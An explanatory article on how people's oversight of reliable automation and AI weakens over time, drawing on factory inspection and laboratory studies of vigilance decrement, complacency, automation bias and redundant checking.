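# How human oversight of AI weakens over time: factory floors as a testbed

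## What people oversee on an automated factory floor

Human oversight of an automated system means watching its work, judging whether that work is right, and stopping or correcting the system when it is not. Factories have depended on oversight for as long as they have had automatic machines. An operator stands near a press, an oven or a robot that does nearly all the work, and steps in when something goes wrong. Over time, people who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less (researchers call this complacency), lose practice at the work it has taken over, and stop responding to its warnings. The catch rate measures the effect of these changes. It is the share of the machine's errors that the person overseeing it finds and deals with.

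People now oversee AI systems in offices, hospitals and software companies too. The share of errors they catch there is often unknown, because nobody knows how many errors there were. On a production line, someone can usually check for errors by measuring the part.

### Robots, cameras, controllers and agents

Human-AI teaming is an arrangement in which a person and an AI system share a task and depend on each other's work. Some writers define it more strictly. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as people and AI agents pursuing shared goals and coordinating as they plan, carry out and evaluate the work. A camera that sorts parts and an operator who re-checks some of them easily meet the first definition but barely meet the second, and oversight can fail under either one.

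Robots are the easiest of these systems to count. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories around the world had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026. Its *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and 1,066 for South Korea. The federation describes the world average as a rise, but *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) gave 177 a year earlier, so the baseline must have changed. Müller calls the share of companies that use robots "still rather small".

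A collaborative robot, or cobot, can work near people without a fence, but it moves more slowly and carries lighter loads. Cobots made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that factories installed in 2023, according to the federation's *How Robots Work Alongside Humans*. In 2024, factories installed more than 64,500 cobots, nearly 12% of all new industrial robots, according to Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*, which used the federation's data. Many cobots do jobs that involve no direct interaction with people, so these figures don't measure how many new robots work with a human partner.

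In camera inspection, an image model at the end of a machine or a line sorts each part into good or defective. Process control software reads temperatures, pressures and speeds, then recommends new settings or makes the change itself. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes a related use, in which AI finds patterns in plant data to anticipate failures.

The newest systems on the factory floor are AI agents, which use tools to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human input. An agent might collect the maintenance history of a recurring fault and propose a cause. *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (Holmes, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case with a simpler AI tool, where the operator still has to check whether the old records apply to the machine in its present condition. Firm numbers for agents on the shop floor are hard to find;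 ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists agentic AI as a key trend and describes what it is meant to do. The International Federation of Robotics also expects AI-driven autonomy to make human oversight more complex and more necessary.

Surveys of AI use in general disagree, mostly because they ask different people. Between 17% and 20% of all US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* found from the same survey that manufacturing ranks in the lower half of sectors for AI use. *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) reports a software vendor's interpretation of the Census data, which is that 87% of US manufacturing facilities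 do not yet use AI. Holmes cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives in which 29% reported using AI or machine learning at the facility or network level, but those executives all worked for large companies. The safest reading is that automation is old and common in factories, while AI is recent and only a minority use it. Most of what we know about people supervising factory machines over many years therefore comes from older kinds of machines.

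### A moulding line, step by step

Injection moulding makes plastic parts by forcing molten plastic into a mould, letting it set, and pushing the part out. *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* (Krause, Paulheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how Teaming.AI, a European research project, added AI inspection to an injection moulding line.

A camera system first checks the quality of each part. If it classifies the part as good with high confidence, the part moves on. If it classifies the part as "not OK" or its confidence is low, the software that coordinates the line can send a request to the operator's screen for a second look. The operator examines the part and decides. The operator can also record whether the system's suggestion was good, and the image model learns from those answers. Krause and colleagues state explicitly that a human makes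 the decision and the AI supports it.

The camera and the operator divide the work of noticing, judging and acting. The camera does most of the noticing, and the screen directs the operator's attention to particular parts. The operator judges the doubtful ones and accepts or rejects them. Sometimes the operator has to do more, because a run of bad parts usually has a cause upstream. Krause and colleagues describe a related case at an automotive supplier, where operators diagnose the machine from the type of defect and its position on the part. The operators form a hypothesis about the cause and choose which setting to adjust, relying mainly on experience and intuition. The project aimed to put that knowledge into a shared database and have machine-learning models suggest settings from it.

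Because of how the line routes its parts, a defective part that the camera passes with high confidence never reaches the operator. This is a silent failure, an error that triggers no alarm, failed test or other outward sign, so the operator can't catch it by watching the screen more carefully. Such errors need not be rare. Krause and colleagues point out that production conditions can drift away from the data on which engineers trained a model without anyone noticing at once, and they rely on people to compensate by watching the right indicators. But watching indicators for drift is a different job from answering requests about single parts, and an operator could answer the requests very well while neglecting the indicators.

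If the operator's answers train the image model, an operator who has slipped into confirming whatever the screen suggests will also feed the model its own mistakes, marked as correct. Krause and colleagues describe a design and report no catch rate for the camera or for the people, so it is unknown whether this happened on the Teaming.AI line.

### Supervisory control and being out of the loop

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. The operator sets targets and limits, an automatic system runs the process from moment to moment, and the operator watches and intervenes when needed. Someone who controls a process manually works on it continuously and learns its state by doing the work, while a supervisor has to look for that information.

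How much work is left for people depends on the degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. The moulding line automates the sensing and analysing for every part and the deciding for easy ones. Giving the software authority to change the mould temperature as well would raise the degree of automation, even if the camera were no better. Some researchers have objected that scales of automation assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defends these scales, arguing that the division can change from hour to hour and that designers have to choose one in any case.

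The operator needs situation awareness to intervene well. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels, which Lou and colleagues summarise as perception, comprehension and projection. On the moulding line, perception is seeing that the last few parts have a dull patch near one edge. Comprehension is realising that the mould is running too cold. Projection is knowing that the whole batch will fail within the hour unless someone intervenes. An operator can have the first level without the other two, which is rather likely when the screen shows one part at a time.

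Comprehension also includes knowing where the machine tends to go wrong, and that knowledge can go out of date. Krause and colleagues cite earlier research by Gagan Bansal and others in which an update made an AI system more accurate but made the person and the system perform worse together. An operator who has learned that the camera struggles with dark plastics may find that this is no longer true after an update.

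The out-of-the-loop problem arises when a person whose situation awareness has dropped must suddenly act. The operator is slow to notice a problem, then slow or clumsy in taking over. The National Academies list three causes: failures of monitoring, vigilance and trust; poor feedback from the automated system; and the lower engagement of people who have less to do. Systems that handle a whole function, from gathering the data to carrying out the action, put people furthest out of the loop. An intermediate degree of automation improves awareness somewhat, but in the committee's view generally not enough to solve the problem. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseer is to know what is going on and be able to take control.

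Much of the research behind these statements used simulated tasks. It is adequate evidence that the degree of automation changes what people notice, but simulations cannot show how this effect develops over a year on the same production line.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory supplies the usual terms for measuring whether oversight has weakened. Suppose an operator re-inspects 1,000 parts that a camera has passed as good, and 20 of them are defective. Rejecting a defective part is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Rejecting a good part is a false alarm. The response threshold is how strong the signs of a defect must be before the operator rejects the part. The numbers below are invented to show the effect of moving the threshold.

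| Outcome | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (defective, rejected) | 18 | 13 |
| Misses (defective, passed) | 2 | 7 |
| False alarms (good, rejected) | 49 | 5 |
| Good parts passed | 931 | 975 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 65% |

Every defective part in this example is an error by the camera, so the catch rate is simply hits divided by 20. It falls from 90% to 65%, and yet the operator's eye for defects has not changed. The standard measure of that ability is d′ (say "d-prime"), the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting each into standard deviations on a bell curve:

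d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

With the low threshold this gives 1.28 − (−1.64), or 2.92, and with the high threshold it gives 0.39 − (−2.57), or 2.96. These are nearly the same, so the operator is only demanding more evidence before rejecting anything. That might be sensible if each false alarm stops the line and the defects are harmless.

Suppose instead that the hits drop to 13 while the false alarms stay at 49. The catch rate is again 65%, but d′ has fallen to about 2.0. This operator has become worse at telling good parts from bad ones, perhaps because they aren't looking properly. A plant that records only the defects that get through cannot tell the two operators apart, even though they need different remedies. Overall accuracy is even less informative here, because someone who passed all 1,000 parts without looking would be right 98% of the time.

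### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who had studied process plant operators, gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (*Automatica*, 1983). She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including handling situations that nobody foresaw.

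She then argued that one of these leftover tasks, taking over a process that has gone wrong, requires more skill than running it on an ordinary day. People keep up a skill by using it, but after automation an operator who used to adjust the machine fifty times a shift does so only a few times a year, always in bad conditions and usually in a hurry. She also saw a problem with monitoring. The plant installed the automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then gave a person the tiring task of checking that it does the job properly.

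Contrary to the usual business case for automation, she concluded that operators of a highly automated plant need more training than their predecessors did, and that operators of the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the most. Nearly forty years later, the National Academies' report still lists her argument among the findings relevant to human-AI teams, and adds that people's workload is likely to be high just when they take over.

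This is an argument rather than an experiment, and how fast skills fade is an empirical question. The argument also assumes that somebody has to take over, which is not always true. When a moulding line misbehaves, the operator can often stop it and fetch an engineer, with some scrap and a late delivery as the result, whereas an aircraft crew cannot stop in mid-flight. Where stopping is cheap and safe, a loss of manual skill does less damage, and the irony applies mainly to the earlier step of noticing that the line should stop.

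### Why a factory is a good place to look

Slow decline is hard to study because researchers need the same people doing the same task for a long time, and a reliable way to check their answers. Factories come unusually close to meeting these conditions. An operator may make the same kind of judgement hundreds of times in a shift, so even a modest fall in the catch rate would show up in the totals. Measuring a part with a gauge, leak-testing it or sawing it open can establish whether it was good, independently of the camera system's output and the operator's judgement. The machines can log the system's recommendation and confidence level, the operator's response and how many seconds it took. Crews are fairly stable, and a line may run for years, long enough to compare a person's first month with their twentieth.

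Factory floors are an imperfect testbed for AI oversight. Some defects, such as a faint mark on a visible surface, are matters of taste, and experienced inspectors will disagree about them. The difficulty of the task also changes as products and settings change. Finally, a plant checks parts against a specification written in advance, whereas an AI agent asked to diagnose a fault or write a program may produce an answer for which no specification exists.

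## How attention moves away from reliable automation

An operator's catch rate can fall during a single shift or over months of working beside the same machine. The fall within a shift is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. It happens even to people watching a plain dial with no automation behind it, and a break can reverse much of it. The slower fall is complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its real error rate and stakes warrant, and so missing its failures. Complacency grows out of what the operator has learned about the machine, so there is little reason to expect a break to reverse it.

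### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers patrolled the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. They had long training and every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. The chapter also cites a 1974 analysis by Teichner, which found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15.

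How much people miss varies a lot between tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from roughly 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started around 70% and ended just above 50%. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect.

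During a long watch, people can become slower to notice subtle signals even when they keep spotting obvious ones. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude were easy to see, and nobody missed them or became significantly slower to spot them. Two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude were harder to notice, because the students had to compare numbers across the screen. Without help from a computer, they took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice such a pair in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. By analogy, factory inspectors should be able to spot a moulded part with a missing corner easily all shift, but may find it harder over time to notice one that is slightly the wrong shade.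 The decline tends to be worse when ordinary, harmless events come quickly, as good parts do on a fast line.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about what exactly declines. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people raise their response threshold, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) side with Broadbent and Gregory in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images for the few that stayed up slightly longer, and both response threshold and sensitivity got worse over time. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by Judi See and colleagues also found that sensitivity declines, by an amount that depends on the task.

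Both sides may be partly measuring something simpler, which is that people stop looking. Suppose the operator from the earlier example, who rejected 18 of 20 defective parts and 49 of 980 good ones, now looks away for three parts in every ten and passes them unseen. On average, hits fall to 12.6 and false alarms to about 34. The catch rate drops from 90% to 63%, and d′ drops from 2.92 to about 2.1. The threshold also seems to have risen, since the operator rejects fewer parts of both kinds. Yet the operator still judges the parts they do look at in the same way. *The vigilance decrement* argues that, across the whole field, the usual statistics make a spell of inattention hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity. A plant that logs only accepted and rejected parts would have the same difficulty.

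Monitoring can apparently wear people out even when it doesn't seem especially hard. Psychologists long explained the decrement as a fall in arousal because watch-keepers have too little to do. But Grier et al. (2003) point to newer studies in which people doing vigilance tasks report a heavy mental workload on a standard questionnaire. Thackray and Touchstone's students, by contrast, rated the effort as average, yet on nine-point scales their tiredness rose from about 5 to 7 and their boredom from about 3 to 6.

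### The experiment with constant and variable reliability

None of this requires a machine that people have come to rely on. To show complacency, researchers had to vary what people learned about the automation while keeping the monitoring time the same. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, did this with 40 people across two experiments, each person completing four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation.

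In the main experiment, people did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. Software did most of the monitoring of the gauges for them. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people, describes the set-up in detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the failure was silent. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself.

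The software's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these people and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

| What people were doing | Share of the software's misses that people caught |
|---|---|
| Three tasks, constant reliability | 33% |
| Three tasks, variable reliability | 82% |
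| Monitoring only | about 97% |

The two multitask groups performed similarly at first but had clearly diverged after about 20 minutes. Fatigue can't explain the gap, because both groups had worked for the same length of time. In the 1992 report, the software also stopped working completely for the last 20 minutes. People who had used only software with constant reliability then improved, but they never caught up with the others.

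Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose software caught only 9 of 16 malfunctions and people whose software caught 14 of 16, and concluded that consistency, more than reliability itself, makes people stop checking. The result is odd, because people working with such poor software should have learned quickly to watch the gauges. The conclusion may be right, but each subgroup probably had only about six people, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

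Overall figures would have hidden the problem well. The better version of the software fixed 87.5% of malfunctions alone. Paired with a person who catches a third of the remainder, it would handle about 92%, compared with about 98% if the person catches 82% of the remainder. A manager might be quite satisfied with 92%, even though the person was missing two out of every three errors that only a person could catch.

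### Why other work matters so much

When people had nothing else to do, they caught about 97% of malfunctions with the same gauges and the same kind of software. So the multitask groups missed malfunctions because they weren't looking at the gauges at the right time, not because the malfunctions were hard to see.

A rough calculation suggests that people rarely looked at the gauges. Each missed malfunction stayed visible for ten seconds. If a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals and always notices a visible malfunction, they need to look about every 12 seconds to catch 82% of malfunctions, but only about every 30 seconds to catch 33%. Someone could go from the first rate to the second without feeling that they had stopped monitoring.

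People can also see when they are neglecting tracking or fuel control. The target visibly wanders off if you let go of the joystick, but usually nothing happens if you ignore the gauges, since the software deals with most malfunctions and the rest vanish after ten seconds. Attention therefore drifts towards tasks where neglect has visible effects. A machine operator who also packs boxes, clears jams and fills in the shift log is in much the same position. The boxes pile up if nobody packs them, but a bad part that the camera has passed goes into a box with the good ones.

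The instructions probably contributed. In the 1992 version the experimenters told people to focus on tracking and fuel because the monitoring was automated, then added that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Some of the neglect was therefore obedience. But everyone heard the same instructions, so they cannot account for the difference between the groups. (Handing the gauges back to the person for a while is one possible remedy, which Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found to improve later monitoring.)

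### A single failure, and a study that found no complacency

In these experiments, the automation missed a malfunction at least every few minutes. Most industrial equipment fails much less often. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Most people caught the failure when monitoring was their only task. Among those who also had the other tasks, only about half caught it when it came early in the session, and fewer did when it came late. Both processes seem to be at work here, with the extra tasks drawing attention away from the gauges and time on watch reducing detection further. Because each person faced only one failure, the experiment measures a group's catch rate but reveals little about any individual's.

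Thackray and Touchstone had looked for complacency earlier and had not found it. Half of their 40 students had a computer aid that flagged pairs of aircraft at the same altitude. Over two hours it flagged 22 of 24 such pairs, missing one early and one near the end. The researchers expected the aided students to grow dependent on the aid and to overlook these two pairs more often than students who had never had one. With 20 students in each group, there were 40 chances per group to find the two pairs. The aided students found 35 and the unaided students found 36.

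The aid slowed people down at first. Aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the first missed pair, compared with 14.1 seconds for unaided students. By the second miss, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, not a meaningful difference. The gap closed mostly because the unaided students got slower. They had been comparing altitudes by eye for nearly two hours, while the aid had spared the others much of that work. The aid may have caused a little complacency but also protected people from some of the vigilance decrement, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out by the end.

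Thackray and Touchstone suggested that motivation might explain the result, because they had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job. The students also had no joystick tracking or fuel tanks to attend to, and all their work was on one screen. This makes the null result fairly easy to reconcile with the 1993 experiment, in which the catch rate was also very high when monitoring was the only task. Thackray and Touchstone thought that a definitive answer might need long field studies that occasionally introduce errors into real or highly realistic work.

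### The attentional account

In their review of these findings, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated task for the operator's attention. When the machine performs well, the operator shifts attention to other work. They then notice fewer of the machine's errors, so it seems more reliable than it is, which seems to justify checking it even less. Noticing a failure can break this cycle, but the operator can only notice one while checking the machine.

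The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Practice can, however, prevent the vigilance decrement. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, described in the National Academies chapter, people practised spotting the same signals for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. That kind of practice makes a signal easier to notice, whereas practice with a dependable machine mostly gives operators more evidence that it is dependable, which is what made them complacent in the first place. An operator with fifteen years on the same line may be excellent at recognising bad parts but still miss one because they aren't looking.

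Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an automation failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of good performance did. This could be why Thackray and Touchstone's students did relatively better at the second miss, though the data can't confirm it.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alarm, against other available evidence. It can lead to omission errors, in which the operator overlooks a fault because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which the operator acts on wrong advice. Suppose software on the moulding line attributes a batch of dull parts to a cold mould and recommends more heat. An operator who turns up the heat even though the temperature reading beside the screen is normal makes a commission error.

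Manzey and colleagues studied commission errors with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, an automated aid named the cause. People could verify the diagnosis by opening a few readings, usually two to four. In two earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues summarise, the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, which 21% of people in one study and 75% in the other followed. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail during training.

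A minority had checked everything and still followed the aid. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggests that some people may see the contradictory reading and discount it, while others may open the reading but not take it in, as when a proofreader misses a repeated word. It is hard to tell from the final decision which happened, but the difference matters in practice. Requiring operators to open every reading would help those who skip readings but do little for those who open them without taking them in.

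Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping effects of where people put their attention, since much of automation bias comes from not looking. They also conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which sounds stronger than the training result above allows. People who saw the aid fail in training relied on it less, so the best reading is probably that training reduces the bias but does not prevent it.

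The evidence on whether more automation makes the bias worse is mixed. In Sarter and Schroeder's study of aircraft icing, pilots did worse with an aid that gave wrong information than with no aid, and worse still when the aid also recommended what to do. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids, ranging from one that only named the fault to one that carried out the whole repair once the person agreed. The bias appeared regardless of the degree of automation.

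### Is complacency a real explanation?

In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected that complacency is a folk model because the word merely relabels what it is supposed to explain. For example, an investigator finds that an operator missed a failure and attributes this to complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed failure. Nothing could prove such an account wrong, and it tends to end the investigation at the operator.

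This criticism is fair when applied to how accident reports have used the word "complacency". The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that all was well. Self-satisfaction is a state of mind, and investigators usually decide that an assumption was unjustified after they know how things turned out. The criticism applies much less to the laboratory work, because Parasuraman and colleagues changed the pattern of reliability and predicted in advance which group would miss more failures, a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

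Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more difficult objection in 2000. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything, and even one who divides their time perfectly will miss some failures, so a miss does not show complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

This objection partly succeeds against the 1993 design. Nobody calculated an ideal rate of looking at the gauges, and a 33% catch rate might have been sensible for people whose instructions favoured the other tasks. The difference between groups is harder to explain this way. In the 1992 account, people with constant reliability faced either 2 or 7 missed malfunctions per block, and people with variable reliability faced 4.5 on average. If everyone was checking at the best rate for the number of failures they faced,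 the variable group's results should have fallen between those of the other two. Instead, they were far better than both. A defender of Moray and Inagaki could reply that an unpredictable machine is worth watching more closely, to find out how well it is currently working. That would explain why the variable group checked so often, but not why people whose software missed 7 of 16 malfunctions in every block seem to have looked no more than people whose software missed 2.

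The life-support experiments come closer to answering the objection, because a known set of readings would verify each diagnosis. But checking all of those readings takes time and is not necessarily the best policy.

### What a check is worth

Moray and Inagaki's point has a practical side, since it means that checking less can be the correct response to a good machine. Suppose that a check costs $0.50 of an operator's time and finds 80% of faults, and that each fault that gets through costs $400. If a share *p* of items is faulty, a check saves 0.8 × $400 × *p* on average, or $320*p*. It pays for itself only if

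320*p* > 0.50, or *p* > 1/640

For 10,000 items, checking every one costs $5,000.

| Faulty items | Faults found | Losses avoided | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 | $32,000 | $27,000 |
| 1 in 640 | 12.5 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4 | $1,600 | −$3,400 |

An operator who no longer checks every item saves the company money when the error rate is 1 in 2,000, but loses it money when the rate is 1 in 100. It would be wrong to call the first case complacency.

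The calculation requires a value for *p*, which the operator learns mostly by checking. If checks find 80% of faults, the operator needs about 2,400 checks in a row without finding a fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 640. The rate may also change after the operator has settled into a routine. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people had to notice, within 100 trials, whether a decision aid had quietly become 5% or 10% less reliable. This is hard because an aid that slips from 90% to 85% makes about 15 errors in 100 items instead of 10, and an unchanged aid would make 15 or more about 7% of the time by chance. Someone who checks one item in five will see about three errors instead of two.

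The 80% detection rate is not fixed either. If a tired or bored operator finds only 40% of the faults they look for, the break-even point moves to 1 in 320, and some checks are no longer worthwhile. People may also put less effort into a check when they know a machine has already done one.

The calculation is also hard to apply to very costly faults. For a fault that costs $10 million, checking is worth the cost if more than 1 item in 16 million is faulty. A line that makes 10,000 parts a day needs over four years to produce that many. Operators can't tell from experience whether the true rate is above or below this threshold, because in both cases they will probably never have seen the fault. Even if they correctly remember that the machine has never gone wrong, that memory is almost useless for deciding whether to check. If the fault could injure someone, a plant may also have good reasons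 not to base the decision on average cost.

The formula also treats each item separately, but factory faults often come in runs. Suppose a mould cracks once in every million parts and produces 500 bad parts in a row. The average fault rate is 1 in 2,000, so according to the formula, checking doesn't pay. But an operator could check every hundredth part and stop the line on finding a bad one, which would cost $5,000 over a million parts. If each check has an independent 80% chance of catching a bad part, about 75 bad parts get through before the line stops. The other 425 would have cost $170,000. An operator who followed the formula would have stopped checking and let all 500 through.

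## How a second check weakens when a machine checks first

Operators who choose when to check a reliable machine tend to check it less and less. A plant can remove that choice by requiring a person to inspect every part after the machine does. With this redundancy, a defect gets through only if both miss it. The benefit depends on whether the person searches as effectively after the machine as they would alone.

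### A robot that marked nearly every defect

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects. Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 saw each image after a robot arm had apparently inspected the board, with red marks around the defects it had found. They were told to find anything the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last, which brought its overall detection rate to 94.8%.

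Each image started out blurred, and the students moved a small window over it with the mouse to sharpen it piece by piece. This let the software record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long they spent on it.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 (85%) of the five defects that the robot missed, while students checking after the robot found 3.3 (66%). Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each image. Both also sped up from about 19 seconds an image to about 11, so a factory manager who tracked only inspection times would not have noticed the difference. Afterwards, both groups said that they had put in a lot of effort and had felt responsible for the task. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that the students checking after the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. Manzey and colleagues had suspected the same of some people in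 the life-support experiments, who opened the right readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

The loss of attention is an inference, because nobody measured it directly. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since each student had only five chances to show it. The reported p-value of 0.029 looks like it came from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

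The robot only appeared to inspect the boards. It moved a webcam over some of them while the students watched, but the experimenters had chosen its marks in advance. Each student took part in a single session of about 90 minutes, and the experimenters excluded anyone who regularly worked with electronics. The result is therefore weak evidence about trained inspectors after months on a line. Onnasch expects the loss to be larger in long, routine shifts with little feedback, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*. Cymek says that only tests with skilled workers in real workplaces can show how large the problem is.

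### What the second check should have added

If the first inspector misses a share *m*₁ of all defects, and the next misses a share *m*₂ of the defects that remain, the share that gets past both is

*m*₁ × *m*₂

The robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%. Students working alone missed 15.4% of those five on average, so a second check of that quality would let through 5.2% × 15.4%, or 0.8% of all defects. Students who checked after the robot missed 34% of the five, which raises the share let through to 1.8%.

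| Who inspects | Defects that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | about 1,540 |
| Robot alone | about 520 |
| Robot, then a person as good as those working alone | about 80 |
| Robot, then a person as good as those behind the robot | about 180 |

The pair still beats either inspector alone. Even with the weaker check, it stops 340 more defects than the robot alone, which is more than three-quarters of the expected gain of 440. But more than twice as many defects reach the customer as the plant had calculated. That may not matter much to a plant deciding whether to have a second check, but it matters a great deal to one that has promised a certain quality based on that calculation.

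The 0.8% figure assumes that the person finds the robot's misses as easily as any other defect. This was true in the experiment, where the students working alone found about 80% of all defects and 85% of the five that counted. A real camera is more likely to miss faint scratches and hairline cracks, which people also find hard to spot. If even a fully attentive person would find only half of the camera's misses, the pair lets through 2.6% of defects. To work out the value of a second check, a plant therefore needs to know how often the inspector finds the defects that the camera misses, rather than the inspector's general catch rate.

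### Two people in a row

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. In classic experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope when others were pulling too. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when the partners' contributions duplicate each other. A person who re-inspects a good machine's work may face all three conditions.

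*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two earlier experiments that Cymek and Manzey ran in 2022 on pairs of human checkers. People checked the quality of chemical products in a simulated plant while also doing two other tasks. Some of them checked second and could see the decisions of a nearly flawless first checker. Over time, these people checked less often than people working alone, and they missed more of the defects that the first checker had let through. Second checkers who could not see the first checker's decisions showed no sign of loafing. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than individuals did.

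In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people had no other tasks while they searched noisy images, modelled on mammograms, for an occasional letter E. When the second checkers could not see earlier marks, nobody loafed, and pairs found 71% of the letters compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people who each detect 40% independently should find about 64% between them, so the pairs did at least as well as two people working separately.

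In the other 2024 experiment, the second checkers saw marks they believed came from a partner. The marks were correct for three blocks and then disappeared, leaving nine letters unmarked in the last block. Second checkers found an average of 3.1 of the nine, and people working alone found 3.2. The second checkers spent less time on each image than first checkers did, but not significantly less than people working alone.

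This result is hard to reconcile with the robot experiment, which also gave people only one task but still found a loss. Working with a machine may differ from working with a person. Or the second checkers may have noticed that the marks had stopped, since they uncovered slightly more of the images in the last block. The robot kept marking most defects, so people working with it had no such warning. With roughly 20 people in each group, the two results may also differ by chance.

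Loafing can be worse when two people monitor a machine at the same time. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that people working in pairs each caught 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and that the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance. A 25% loss isn't enough by itself to cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose someone alone would catch 60% of failures and each member of a pair catches 45%. If their misses were independent, the pair would catch about 70%. So either the partners tended to miss the same failures, or pairs had a small advantage that the experiment did not detect.

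### When there is little left to find

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when targets are rare, could also explain the robot experiment's result without involving teamwork. A student working alone came across a defect in about a quarter of the images. A student checking after the robot had no unmarked defects to find in the first 240 images and only five in the last 80. The experiment can't separate this effect from loafing, because the robot's reliable marking also left few new defects for the student to find.

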